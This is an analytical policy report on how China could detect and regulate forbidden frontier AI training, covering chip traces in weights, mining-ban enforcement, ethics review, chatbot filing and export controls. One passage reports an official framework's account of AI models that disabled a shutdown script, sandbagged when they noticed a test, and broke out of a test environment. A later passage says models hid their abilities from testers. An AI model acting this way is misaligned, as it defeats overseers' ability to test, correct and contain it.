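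Investigators can sometimes tell from a finished model which chips trained it. UnemploymentLabs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software fills the weights with random values before training, in an order that depends on the chip, and some of those values survive unchanged. The group matched six Chinese models released since April 2026 to Blackwell chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights on a physical Blackwell chip. It also tested 24 models whose makers had disclosed their hardware and identified the hardware correctly for all of them.

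Checking a model's weights for traces of the chips that trained it is like a DNA test on a child, because it can only be done after the fact. It also requires access to the weights, which a company with a secret model won't publish. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers stress that the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. Chips rented abroad would leave the same traces as chips smuggled into China.

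### A forbidden run in a lawful data centre

The simplest option for a big company is to run the forbidden training on a cluster that officials already know about and call it something else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 33,000 chips used in a 10^26 run are a little over 1 per cent of that. A company with a few hundred thousand chips could assign a tenth of them to the run without building or buying anything, or drawing more electricity than usual.

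The Xinhua Hospital trial is the closest biomedical parallel to forbidden AI training, because the evidence was in the hospital's files and an inspector would have learned nothing by looking at the building.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a Chinese company disguising one training run as another to deceive its own government. That is weak reassurance, because companies have had no general limit on training compute to evade, and the disguise would leave no physical sign for power meters or satellites to detect. To catch it, inspectors would need logs showing which jobs ran on which chips, a way to check that the company hadn't altered them, and staff who could read them.

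Physical evidence is most useful for catching a newcomer who secretly builds a large cluster, but hardly anybody could afford to build one. To catch the firms that can, officials would depend on records and insiders, which were not enough without journalists in either He Jiankui's case or Qiu Zilong's.

### What happened when China banned mining

China has already tried to police computation directly. In spring 2021, the central government ordered a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, in which computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle to earn bitcoin. Local officials relied mainly on electricity records and tip-offs. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting mines in May, and in June Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected ones.

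China had about half of the world's Bitcoin mining before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The Cambridge researcher Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share had started to fall before the crackdown in June. Its measured share was zero in July and August.

China's share of global bitcoin mining was 22.3 per cent in September 2021, the second highest in the world, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban*. It stayed near 20 per cent through January 2022. The earlier figure of zero was probably wrong. The Cambridge team gets its figures from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings, and the pools' location data show where members connect from. Miners in China had apparently disguised their locations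 with foreign internet connections and stopped once they felt safe. The team thought many had moved to small, scattered sites with electricity from outside the public grid.

The ban still achieved a lot. Even on the later figures, China lost more than half its share, and many miners moved. Rauchs reported in *Geographic shift* that between April and August 2021 the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. The false zero for China somewhat inflated both August figures.

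The latest estimate, from the data company Hashrate Index, is that China had 12 per cent of Bitcoin mining in 2026, third after the United States and Russia (Bitcoinist, *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%*). The whole network was then making about 953 million trillion guesses a second. If Chinese machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is typical of fairly modern equipment, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, roughly as much as 50 of the 43 MW training runs. Five years after the ban, miners in China seem to be using that much electricity without officials stopping them.

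Chinese authorities may have tolerated some of the cryptocurrency mining rather than failed to notice it, and some local governments may have wanted the income. Still, the mining record is a reason not to assume that the authorities will automatically notice large amounts of illicit computing.

Training should be easier to police than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so an operator can split a thousand of them among barns and basements and lose almost nothing. Training chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one place on very fast connections, and splitting them up wastes much of their work. Miners can switch off for an inspection and start again the next day. A training run can also resume from a saved copy, but its expensive chips stand idle during the pause. Mining takes little expertise and earns money almost at once, so thousands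 of people can take it up. Only a few dozen Chinese organisations could attempt a frontier training run, and officials know all of them.

In one respect, Bitcoin mining was easier to detect than AI training. Every solved Bitcoin puzzle is public, so anyone can work out how much computing the network uses worldwide, and location data from mining pools allow a rough breakdown by country. Outsiders used this method to learn that miners had returned in China despite the ban. AI training has no public total, so researchers couldn't use the same method to find a forbidden cluster there.

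## Which rules made after the gene-editing scandal reach AI?

Officials who find a hidden computing cluster can punish its owner only if a rule forbids what the owner is doing with it. China has written many rules about risky science since He Jiankui's announcement. Those that carry prison sentences apply only to medicine. Several others cover AI, but they work through ethics committees and carry much weaker penalties.

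| Rule | Date | Issued by | Covers AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime of implanting edited or cloned embryos | In force March 2021 | National legislature | No |
| Ethical norms for AI | September 2021 | Expert committee on AI governance | Yes |
| Opinions on ethics in science and technology | March 2022 | Communist Party and State Council (the cabinet) | Yes |
| Ethics review of life science and medical research on people | February 2023 | Health ministry and three other bodies | Only as part of such research |
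| Trial measures on ethics review | In force December 2023 | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Yes |
| Measures on AI ethics review | March 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Yes, and nothing else |
| Regulation on new biomedical technologies | In force May 2026 | State Council | No |

### The new crime stops at embryos

Legislators took 27 months to close the gap that prosecutors had worked around in He Jiankui's case. Since 1 March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* gives the wording and explains why lawyers had been uneasy about the original conviction. The old law did not mention gene editing, and prosecutors had mostly used it against people who offered dangerous treatments. It wasn't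 obvious that editing embryos was a medical service, or that risks still largely theoretical counted as "serious consequences".

The new offence removes those doubts. It applies to anyone, including a licensed fertility doctor. It forbids the implantation itself, so prosecutors don't have to show that the child was harmed. The penalty is up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious and three to seven years if they are especially serious, plus a fine. Law academics had thought a ten-year sentence possible under the old charge, so the change made a conviction more certain but didn't make the punishment harsher.

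It also gives the police a reason to act earlier, because Chinese criminal law punishes preparation for a crime. Officers who learned that somebody was forging approvals and recruiting couples could in principle step in before any embryo was placed in a womb.

Even within gene editing, the offence doesn't cover somatic editing, or editing an embryo and studying it in a dish. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, lists other weaknesses. Legislators revise the law more slowly than the techniques change, police struggle to gather evidence from specialised experiments, and several agencies share oversight, which can leave gaps or lead them to punish the same act twice.

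None of this could apply to an AI developer. The legislature also added an offence of collecting or smuggling human genetic material, which has equally little to do with training a model.

### Hospitals file their studies

In February 2023, the health ministry and three other bodies issued new ethics review measures for research on people. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) described the 2021 draft, which extended the older rules from biomedicine to all the life sciences. The 2023 measures were already in place when Xinhua Hospital's committee approved the gene-editing trial.

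Under a stricter draft that the ministry proposed in 2019, hospitals would have needed government approval before starting any clinical study of a new biomedical technology, according to the ministry's explanatory note. Provincial officials would have approved studies of low or medium risk, and the national ministry would have made the final decision on high-risk ones. Peng and colleagues report that the draft classed gene editing as high-risk. If the draft had become law by January 2025, national officials would have had to examine the Shanghai girl's treatment before doctors injected it.

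The State Council took about six years to issue the regulation, Order No. 818, which has been in force since 1 May 2026. The final version is less strict on research. Hospitals now file their clinical studies with the health authorities and need national approval only to put a treatment into clinical use. Draft rules that the National Health Commission published in April 2026 would limit that approval to highly personalised treatments and treatments for rare diseases, and only where no drug that works in a similar way is on the market or in late-stage trials. According to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026), the draft is also meant to stop some institutions from profiting from experimental treatment.

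Filing may turn out to be stricter than it sounds, as it did for chatbots. *重磅生物医学新技术/IIT 新规（818 号令）正式生效* (顾, 郑杜 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions a filing guide for stem cells and other human cells that a Guangdong quality-control centre published in February, before the regulation took effect. After a few months of practice, we can't tell whether health officials will refuse filings or simply collect them.

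Order No. 818 covers medical techniques that act on the human body at the level of cells or molecules and that nobody has yet used clinically in China. It would apply to such a treatment designed by an AI model, but not to the model itself.

### Ethics review for every science

The part of China's response that reaches AI began in October 2019, when the country set up a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The committee has subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI. In March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening ethics governance that set out principles and described the committee's role. Peng and colleagues see these steps as a shift in Chinese policy towards precaution.

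The government let each institution keep making the first decision on research proposals and added a second review for a short list of projects. It could instead have required researchers to take their most dangerous proposals to a national committee. Sixth Tone had argued for something like that, asking why a local hospital should have had the power to approve an experiment like He Jiankui's.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in force since December 2023, require an organisation that works in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if its research touches on sensitive ethical areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting, and a project needs approval from two-thirds of those present.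 The committee normally decides within 30 days and checks on the project at least once a year.

Projects on the list then go to a panel of outside experts appointed by the province or the responsible national ministry. Nobody from the original committee may sit on it. The panel needs a two-thirds majority, and the organisation's committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

The list has seven entries:

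- creating new species that could greatly affect people or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and growing the result in an animal's womb
- basic research that alters the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos
- clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness
- systems that fuse people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
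- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

The last three entries on the list cover AI. Somatic gene editing isn't on the list, so the first attempt anywhere to edit genes in a patient's brain did not need the second review, although a chatbot that might sway public opinion did. This suggests that officials in 2023 were not mainly worried about harm to individual patients.

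### What the 2026 measures add for AI

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate rules for AI in August 2025, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Ten departments issued the final text on 20 March 2026. It took effect that day, and the government announced it on 3 April.

These measures cover research and development, so on paper they apply before anyone trains a model, unlike chatbot filing. The head of an AI project that could pose ethical risks must apply to the company's own committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable one. The application describes the project's goals, funding, staff, algorithms, data sources, testing and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Reviewers check whether the system is robust, whether its users can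 control and interrupt it, and whether the developer logs each stage of the work. They can reject the project or suspend it later.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an English translation, compares the new system to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but a drug company applies to a state regulator, while an AI company sends most of its applications to a committee it set up itself.

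The AI list has three entries, almost word for word the same as in 2023. Neither the 2025 draft nor the final text added anything to them, although AI models improved greatly in the meantime. None of the three mentions models that could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or escape their developer's control. Training compute isn't on the list or among the things an applicant must report. The list does cover autonomous systems that could hurt people, and a careful committee might extend that entry to a powerful general-purpose model, but the committee itself decides whether a project is on the list.

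The two ministries responsible can at any time change the list of research that needs a second review. If Beijing wanted that review for every training run above some amount of compute, officials could add one line to the list, without new legislation. This is probably the most useful result of the gene-editing scandal for regulating AI, since the committees, the expert panels and a national registration platform already exist.

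Who does the second review depends on who owns the developer. According to the industry ministry's explanation of the measures, companies owned by the central government, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to the national ministry responsible for them. Everyone else applies to the province. DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou, so its applications would go to officials in Zhejiang, who may pass the work to a service centre. China's best-known AI developers are mostly private, so the outside check on them is mostly local. If a local government backed a project against central policy, the same government would choose the experts who review it.

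The measures also contain a large exemption, which lets a developer skip the expert review if its activity already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided that those procedures include ethics requirements. The industry ministry says this is meant to reduce the burden on companies. For a public chatbot, it could remove the outside review before training and leave only the filing afterwards. A company that keeps a model for internal use has nothing to file, so it would still need the expert review, but outsiders would be least likely to hear about its project.

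Another weakness is that a company could start and finish a large training run between reviews, since a run takes about 100 days and a listed project gets a follow-up review about every six months. The head of the project is supposed to report any change in risk between reviews, but that person has to notice the change and be willing to report it.

The draft was stricter on one point that matters for dangerous models, because it required applicants to assess risks from the intended use, misuse and abuse of their technology. The final text requires them to assess only the risks from its expected application, so a developer could honestly meet the requirement without considering what a criminal might do with the model. The final text is stricter on other points. For instance, it adds privacy to the review and bars a service centre from doing both the first and second reviews of the same project.

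In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that contain national pilot zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's news report *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. Both are real problems, but they are very different from an AI system that nobody can withdraw.

### What a company risks by skipping the review

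The violations listed in the 2023 measures include forging an ethics approval (as He Jiankui did), starting a project without one, and going beyond what the committee approved. The measures refer to other laws for the penalties. They also state that anyone who has committed a crime will face criminal liability, but this clause creates no new crime.

The AI measures cite four laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The draft measures cited only the last. The first three carry heavy penalties for companies. Fines for serious breaches of the personal information law, for example, can reach 5 per cent of a year's turnover. But these three laws protect networks and data, so a company could train a very dangerous model on lawfully obtained data in a secure data centre without breaking any of them.

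The law on scientific progress fits better, because it forbids research that violates scientific ethics or endangers the public. Officials can order the offender to correct the work, confiscate illegal gains, take back state funding and bar people from publicly funded research for a time. Some of these penalties resemble those the Shanghai researchers received. They would hurt a university laboratory much more than a private company that pays for its research with investors' money.

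Both sets of measures are recent. Their texts set out the available penalties, but not how often officials impose them or how often committees refuse a project. The organisations involved send annual reports to a government platform, and reports on the first year of the AI measures are not due until the end of March 2027.

### Would a company's committee do better than a hospital's?

The rules for review committees are similar in both fields, and the organisation under review pays for the committee's staff and office. The 2023 measures require the organisation to ensure that the committee works independently. They also require outside members but do not set a number. If five members attend a meeting and only one is an outsider, the four employees can approve a project over the outsider's objection, because approval takes two-thirds of those present, which here means four votes.

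A vice-president of Xinhua Hospital chaired its committee, and nothing in the measures prevents an AI company from making a similar appointment. The company's committee would probably be weaker still. A hospital reviews hundreds of studies and can refuse one without much harm to itself. An AI company's survival may depend on its largest training run, and the people voting on it may own shares. Medical researchers also have decades of practice in deciding what a safety test must show before a patient receives a drug, while there is no agreed list of tests that would show a new AI model to be safe.

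Committee members at a private company also have less to fear from the city than Xinhua's did, and more to fear from their employer. However, the 2023 measures set penalties for members who help with forgery, do favours or neglect their duties.

The AI measures allow review by an outside service centre, an alternative that Xinhua's researchers didn't use. A centre works under government supervision and reviews projects for many clients, so it should have less stake in any one project. But it may come to depend on those clients for business, and a company can choose whether to use a centre unless its own committee isn't capable of the review. On balance, an AI company's committee is probably no more independent than Xinhua's was, and may well be less so.

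More independence might not have saved the girl in Shanghai, because the committee there saw the gap in the evidence and still approved the trial. Three years earlier, Peng and colleagues had argued that no law gave such committees real authority, that the punishments for ignoring them might be too weak, and that the requirement for review therefore existed "in name only". They proposed review at a higher level for the most serious cases.

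The rules for handling complaints have a similar flaw. Anyone may report a violation, but organisations are mainly responsible for investigating their own staff, an arrangement that did not help the parents in Shanghai. If the organisation itself is under suspicion, the authority above it investigates. A private company has no authority above it in this sense, so the province's science department would have to organise the investigation.

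### The crime that AI doesn't have

Chinese criminal law appears to have no offence of training or releasing a dangerous AI model. The nearest equivalent in the post-2018 record is a set of AI ethics norms issued in September 2021 by the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs. Under these norms, developers should ensure that AI always stays under human control and that people can stop a system at any time. Gene editing was in a similar position under the 2003 guidelines, whose prohibition became a crime only 18 years later, after a scandal. Those guidelines were more specific than the principle of human control, though, because they named a prohibited act.

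Prosecutors could try to stretch a general offence, as they did with He Jiankui. Judging from the wording of the Criminal Law, four offences look possible.

| Existing offence | How it might apply to AI | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal business operations | Selling access to a model without a required approval | The seller must have broken a statute or a State Council rule, and the AI ethics measures come from ministries |
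| Endangering public safety by dangerous means | Releasing a model that the developer knew could cause mass harm | The danger must be comparable to arson or an explosion |
| Refusing to carry out network security duties | Keeping a service running after officials ordered changes | It applies to network services and only after an official order |
| Supplying hacking tools or spreading destructive programs | Releasing a model built for cyberattacks | A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so intent is hard to prove |

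Any prediction of how a Chinese court would treat such a case is a guess. Sixth Tone interpreted the decision to prosecute He Jiankui as partly a way of sending a message. If the government wanted to send another, it could presumably find a charge, since courts can be flexible when the political aims are clear.

Stretching the law would be harder for AI, though. The charge against He Jiankui succeeded because he had no medical licence, and nobody needs a licence to train a model. A prosecutor could cite a missing ethics approval, but that requirement comes from a ministerial rule. Sixth Tone argued that ministry-level guidelines failed to stop He Jiankui partly because local authorities apply them unevenly. A State Council regulation, like the one issued for biomedicine in 2026, would give prosecutors a much stronger legal basis.

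All four offences also depend on a service, a release or some actual danger to the public. None clearly covers a company that trains a model and keeps it on its own computers, which is when advocates of a halt most want the state to step in. The law on embryos now allows the police to act during the preparations, but there is no equivalent law for AI.

The lack of a criminal offence matters less when officials already know about a project and only want to stop it. The science ministry ordered He Jiankui's team to stop long before anyone had settled on a charge, and a Chinese AI company would be very unlikely to defy a similar order. A criminal offence matters more for deterring developers who think they won't be noticed. Under the post-2018 rules, they risk at most administrative penalties, after an investigation that their own company is supposed to begin.

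## What does China punish AI companies for now?

Chinese regulators often penalise AI businesses, almost always for what those businesses show or sell to the public. In 2026 regulators removed thousands of AI websites, apps and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and fined small firms for exploiting famous names. They are not publicly known to have punished a company for training a model that was too dangerous.

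### How a chatbot gets permission

The CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025), Article 17 requires providers to register any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before launch. Providers must show that their model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

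In practice the company goes through four steps:

1. It assembles a file showing that it trained the model on lawful data, followed the rules for labelling that data, and has a plan for monitoring the service after launch.
2. It tests the model against the 31 risks in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. They cover banned content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, individual rights and unreliable service.
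3. It applies to the CAC's office in its own province, where officials check the file and put their own questions to the model.
4. The CAC in Beijing makes the final decision and adds the service to a public list.

The tests have numerical pass marks. Under the February 2024 version of the requirements, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It drew at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones, so a company couldn't pass by making it refuse everything.

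The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have little chance of approval. A business that builds its product on another company's approved model goes through a shorter registration with the local office.

### What the filing rules leave out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company can therefore train a model of any size, let its engineers use it to write code or design the next model, and offer it only to customers abroad, all without filing. Other laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity, still apply, and on paper the ethics review rules cover some of this work.

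The exemption is sensible for a university experimenting with a small model. For a frontier developer, it means the state's only hands-on test comes late. A company could finish training in January, use the model in its own research all spring and apply in June, when it wants to launch a product. If the model was dangerous to have inside the company, the state would not test it until five months after training ended.

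### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against "improper AI application practices" as part of its annual Qinglang drives to clean up the internet. The figures for the first phase come from Global Times, and those for the second from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| | First phase | Second phase, to 2 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets | Unregistered models, weak safety review and filtering, poisoned training data, missing labels on AI-made content | Disinformation, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
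| Products | Over 14,000 websites, apps and agents removed | Over 2,400 websites and apps dealt with |
| Accounts | Over 26,000 suspended | Over 49,000 penalised |
| Pieces of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Other | Over 1,300 product listings and nine open-source datasets taken down | |

The number of penalised accounts nearly doubled in the second phase. The number of products fell, but officials were looking for different violations and counted different things, so the drop doesn't show that enforcement weakened.

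The first phase is more relevant to controlling developers because it targeted unregistered models. The CAC can find and remove AI products on a large scale, and it opened a platform where the public could report them. But thousands of these products had already launched before officials removed them, so many small operators evidently weren't very worried about the rules. The nine datasets are the only items in either list that a developer would use for training, and officials found those because somebody had published them.

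### Small operators and large platforms

The campaign notices give totals and describe examples, such as accounts that used face-swapping to impersonate public figures, but the news reports name no punished company. The best source for names and fines is a set of five "typical cases" that the market regulator published in February 2026, translated in National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026). The large targets in the table come from Mills (2026), *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, which deserves some caution because it is a second-hand report on a trade news site.

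| Target | Violation | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing Aolande, a small software seller | Used DeepSeek's name and logo to promote an unrelated "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool" | Order to stop; fine of 5,000 yuan |
| Shanghai Entropy Cloud, a small chatbot operator | Sold a service called "ChatGPT Online" as the Chinese version of ChatGPT | Order to stop; fine of 62,693 yuan |
| Shanghai Qiaopin, a seller of AI calling software | Helped loan brokers pose as banks in automated calls | Order to stop; fine of 200,000 yuan |
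| An engineer surnamed Min | Downloaded 15.88 gigabytes of his employer's AI code | Order to stop; fine of 360,000 yuan |
| Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, all ByteDance apps | Failed to label AI-made content properly | Warnings and orders to correct the fault |

The market regulator brought its cases under unfair competition law, so none of them concerned model safety. Three of the four fines in the table protected the name or code of another company (DeepSeek, Min's employer, or OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT). The regulator chose to publicize these cases, which suggests what it wanted other companies to notice, but it may have imposed heavier fines elsewhere.

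Large companies mostly appear in the official accounts as helpers. Global Times reported that Huawei added checks on AI registration to its app store, Zhipu built a model for screening images and text, and DeepSeek added software to catch manipulated training data. The CAC said that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their reviews. Large companies may break fewer rules because they employ compliance staff, or officials may correct them in private.

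The fines are too small to worry a frontier developer. Since January 2026 the maximum under the amended Cybersecurity Law has been 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, according to Mills. The training run of 10^26 FLOP discussed earlier needs about 33,000 H100 chips for 100 days, or 79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $158 million, and the maximum fine would add about 1 per cent to that. An order to take a chatbot offline would do far more damage, but only to a company with a public chatbot.

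Officials have also acted against an AI agent because of what it might do on its own. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. In March central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, as Zhang and colleagues recount. The regulators acted within weeks, without waiting for a disaster. But telling state-controlled organisations to stop using a product is much easier than telling a private developer to stop building one.

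### A safety framework without penalties

The CAC's concerns have grown well beyond content. On 14 September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which it wrote under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). In it, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human control.

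China now has an official list of AI warning signs that closely resembles the concerns of Western safety researchers. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had spoken on 1 September about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a broadcast interview that the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). TC260 calls on the country to study common norms for catastrophic risks and to keep AI under human control, but the paragraph that mentions catastrophe also makes innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*).

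The framework's influence will depend on the standards and rules that officials base on it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes how the framework guides national standards, which guide rules for each industry and then company practice. The commentary also describes later parts of the framework, which grade risks on five levels and call for each AI agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, with a person approving its riskiest actions.

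Binding rules seem closest for AI agents. The Standard reported that a May 2026 policy from the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry requires developers to get better at noticing, interrupting and reversing an agent's misbehaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

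### Export controls with a compute threshold

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed the newest controls, which would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

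The proposed bans cover technology for using AI to write and mutate malicious code, models trained on what the state classes as core data, and agents for sensitive settings such as national defence. The licence requirement covers, among other things, AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities and the core technology of leading models. That includes a model's weights, important saved copies from training, source code, and methods for making training and use more efficient. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model counts as leading if it meets any one of three tests:

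- developers used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- it ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance, usage or safety

Chinese officials have therefore written a training compute threshold into a draft rule, at the same level as California's. No released Chinese model seems to reach it yet, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test matters more today because ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models that pass it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. More will follow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

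These tests would apply when a company sends the technology abroad. A company could train a model far above all three thresholds and keep it in China without asking the Commerce Ministry for permission. It could also sell access to foreigners over the internet. The ministry told reporters that online services are not technology exports, even when a restricted model runs them, because it looks at whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country (IT之家, 2026).

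The ministry also promised automatic licences, which it describes as export on filing, for publishing a restricted model's weights. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry said the controls were meant to keep AI under human control. Automatic licences for open releases fit that aim badly, since nobody can recall published weights. A foreign buyer who licenses a model privately would face more scrutiny than someone who downloads its published weights.

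ChinaTalk interprets the controls on leading models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber tools and training data as mainly protecting state security. That seems right, because if the controls on leading models were mainly for safety, the open release would be the most worrying export.

### Two companies register their open releases

One part of the October announcement is already binding. Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 listed technologies has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

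Within a week, a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and the procedures for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax told reporters that it had registered "some recently released and forthcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, although the post it quotes describes a registration.

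The difference matters because officials can refuse an approval. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the interim registration is separate from a licence and exists to inform the ministry about exports and guard against risks. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form covers the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value, but not safety test results, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). Exame also notes that the state account named no model versions or destination countries, so outsiders can't tell what DeepSeek and MiniMax registered.

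DeepSeek's models were available abroad long before this, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, but a central ministry now hears about an open release beforehand. The ministry could phone the company and ask it to wait, and the company would probably agree, though no such request is publicly known.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft.

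| Control | Status in mid-November 2026 | What officials can stop with it | What it doesn't reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing under the 2023 measures | Binding | The launch of a public AI service in China | Training, internal use, services offered only abroad |
| Qinglang campaigns | Annual | Services and content already online | Anything that never goes online |
| Safety framework | Guidance | Nothing by itself | |
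| Export registration | Binding | Transfers abroad that a company hasn't registered | Training, use in China, online access from abroad |
| Revised export list | Draft | Transfers of listed technology, by ban or refusal of a licence | The same, plus open releases while their licences stay automatic |

### If China can test for content, can it test for catastrophe?

Zhang and colleagues think China could use the filing system against much worse dangers than banned content. They point first to Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Two months earlier, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law also treats prevention and early warning as part of emergency response, so these statements commit the state to acting before incidents as well as after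 them.

Developers in other countries prepare for AI catastrophes by writing frontier safety policies. In these, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, promises to test for them, and says what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Zhang and colleagues propose that China require such a policy in each company's filing. They would also add tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed, to the existing 31 risk tests. The CAC could then refuse to register a model that failed the new tests.

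They cite the existing standard as evidence that this is feasible. They take its detailed technical requirements and numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards for what models can do. A bolder version of the argument would be that a state able to make every chatbot avoid a very long and changing list of political topics can surely make a few dozen companies run biology tests.

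The bolder version is right about the government's power over AI companies. Those that want Chinese customers have to file, and they already pay for far more burdensome tests than Zhang and colleagues propose. In February 2024, TC260 also told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. But these are not among the 31 risks that companies now have to test for.

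The argument is weaker on detection, because banned content is unusually easy to check for. Anybody can ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject. If 1 per cent of its answers break the rules, an official who asks 300 random questions has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99^300). If only one answer in a thousand is bad, the same chance takes 3,000 questions, which a script could easily ask in a day. Users also find bad answers by accident and post screenshots, so a company that passed the test dishonestly would soon be caught.

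This kind of test doesn't reveal dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that refuses all 3,000 questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and somebody who obtains the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. To measure a model's abilities, testers need specialists, time, access to a version without safeguards, and a model that performs as well as it can. TC260's examples include models that hid their abilities from testers. The 90 per cent pass mark is also unsuitable for dangerous capabilities, since one working recipe in a thousand attempts could be too many.

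A clear failure would also take longer to surface. A bad political answer embarrasses the CAC the same day, but a model that could help make a weapon looks ordinary until somebody uses it for that purpose, so neither the company nor the regulator gets regular evidence that their tests are too weak.

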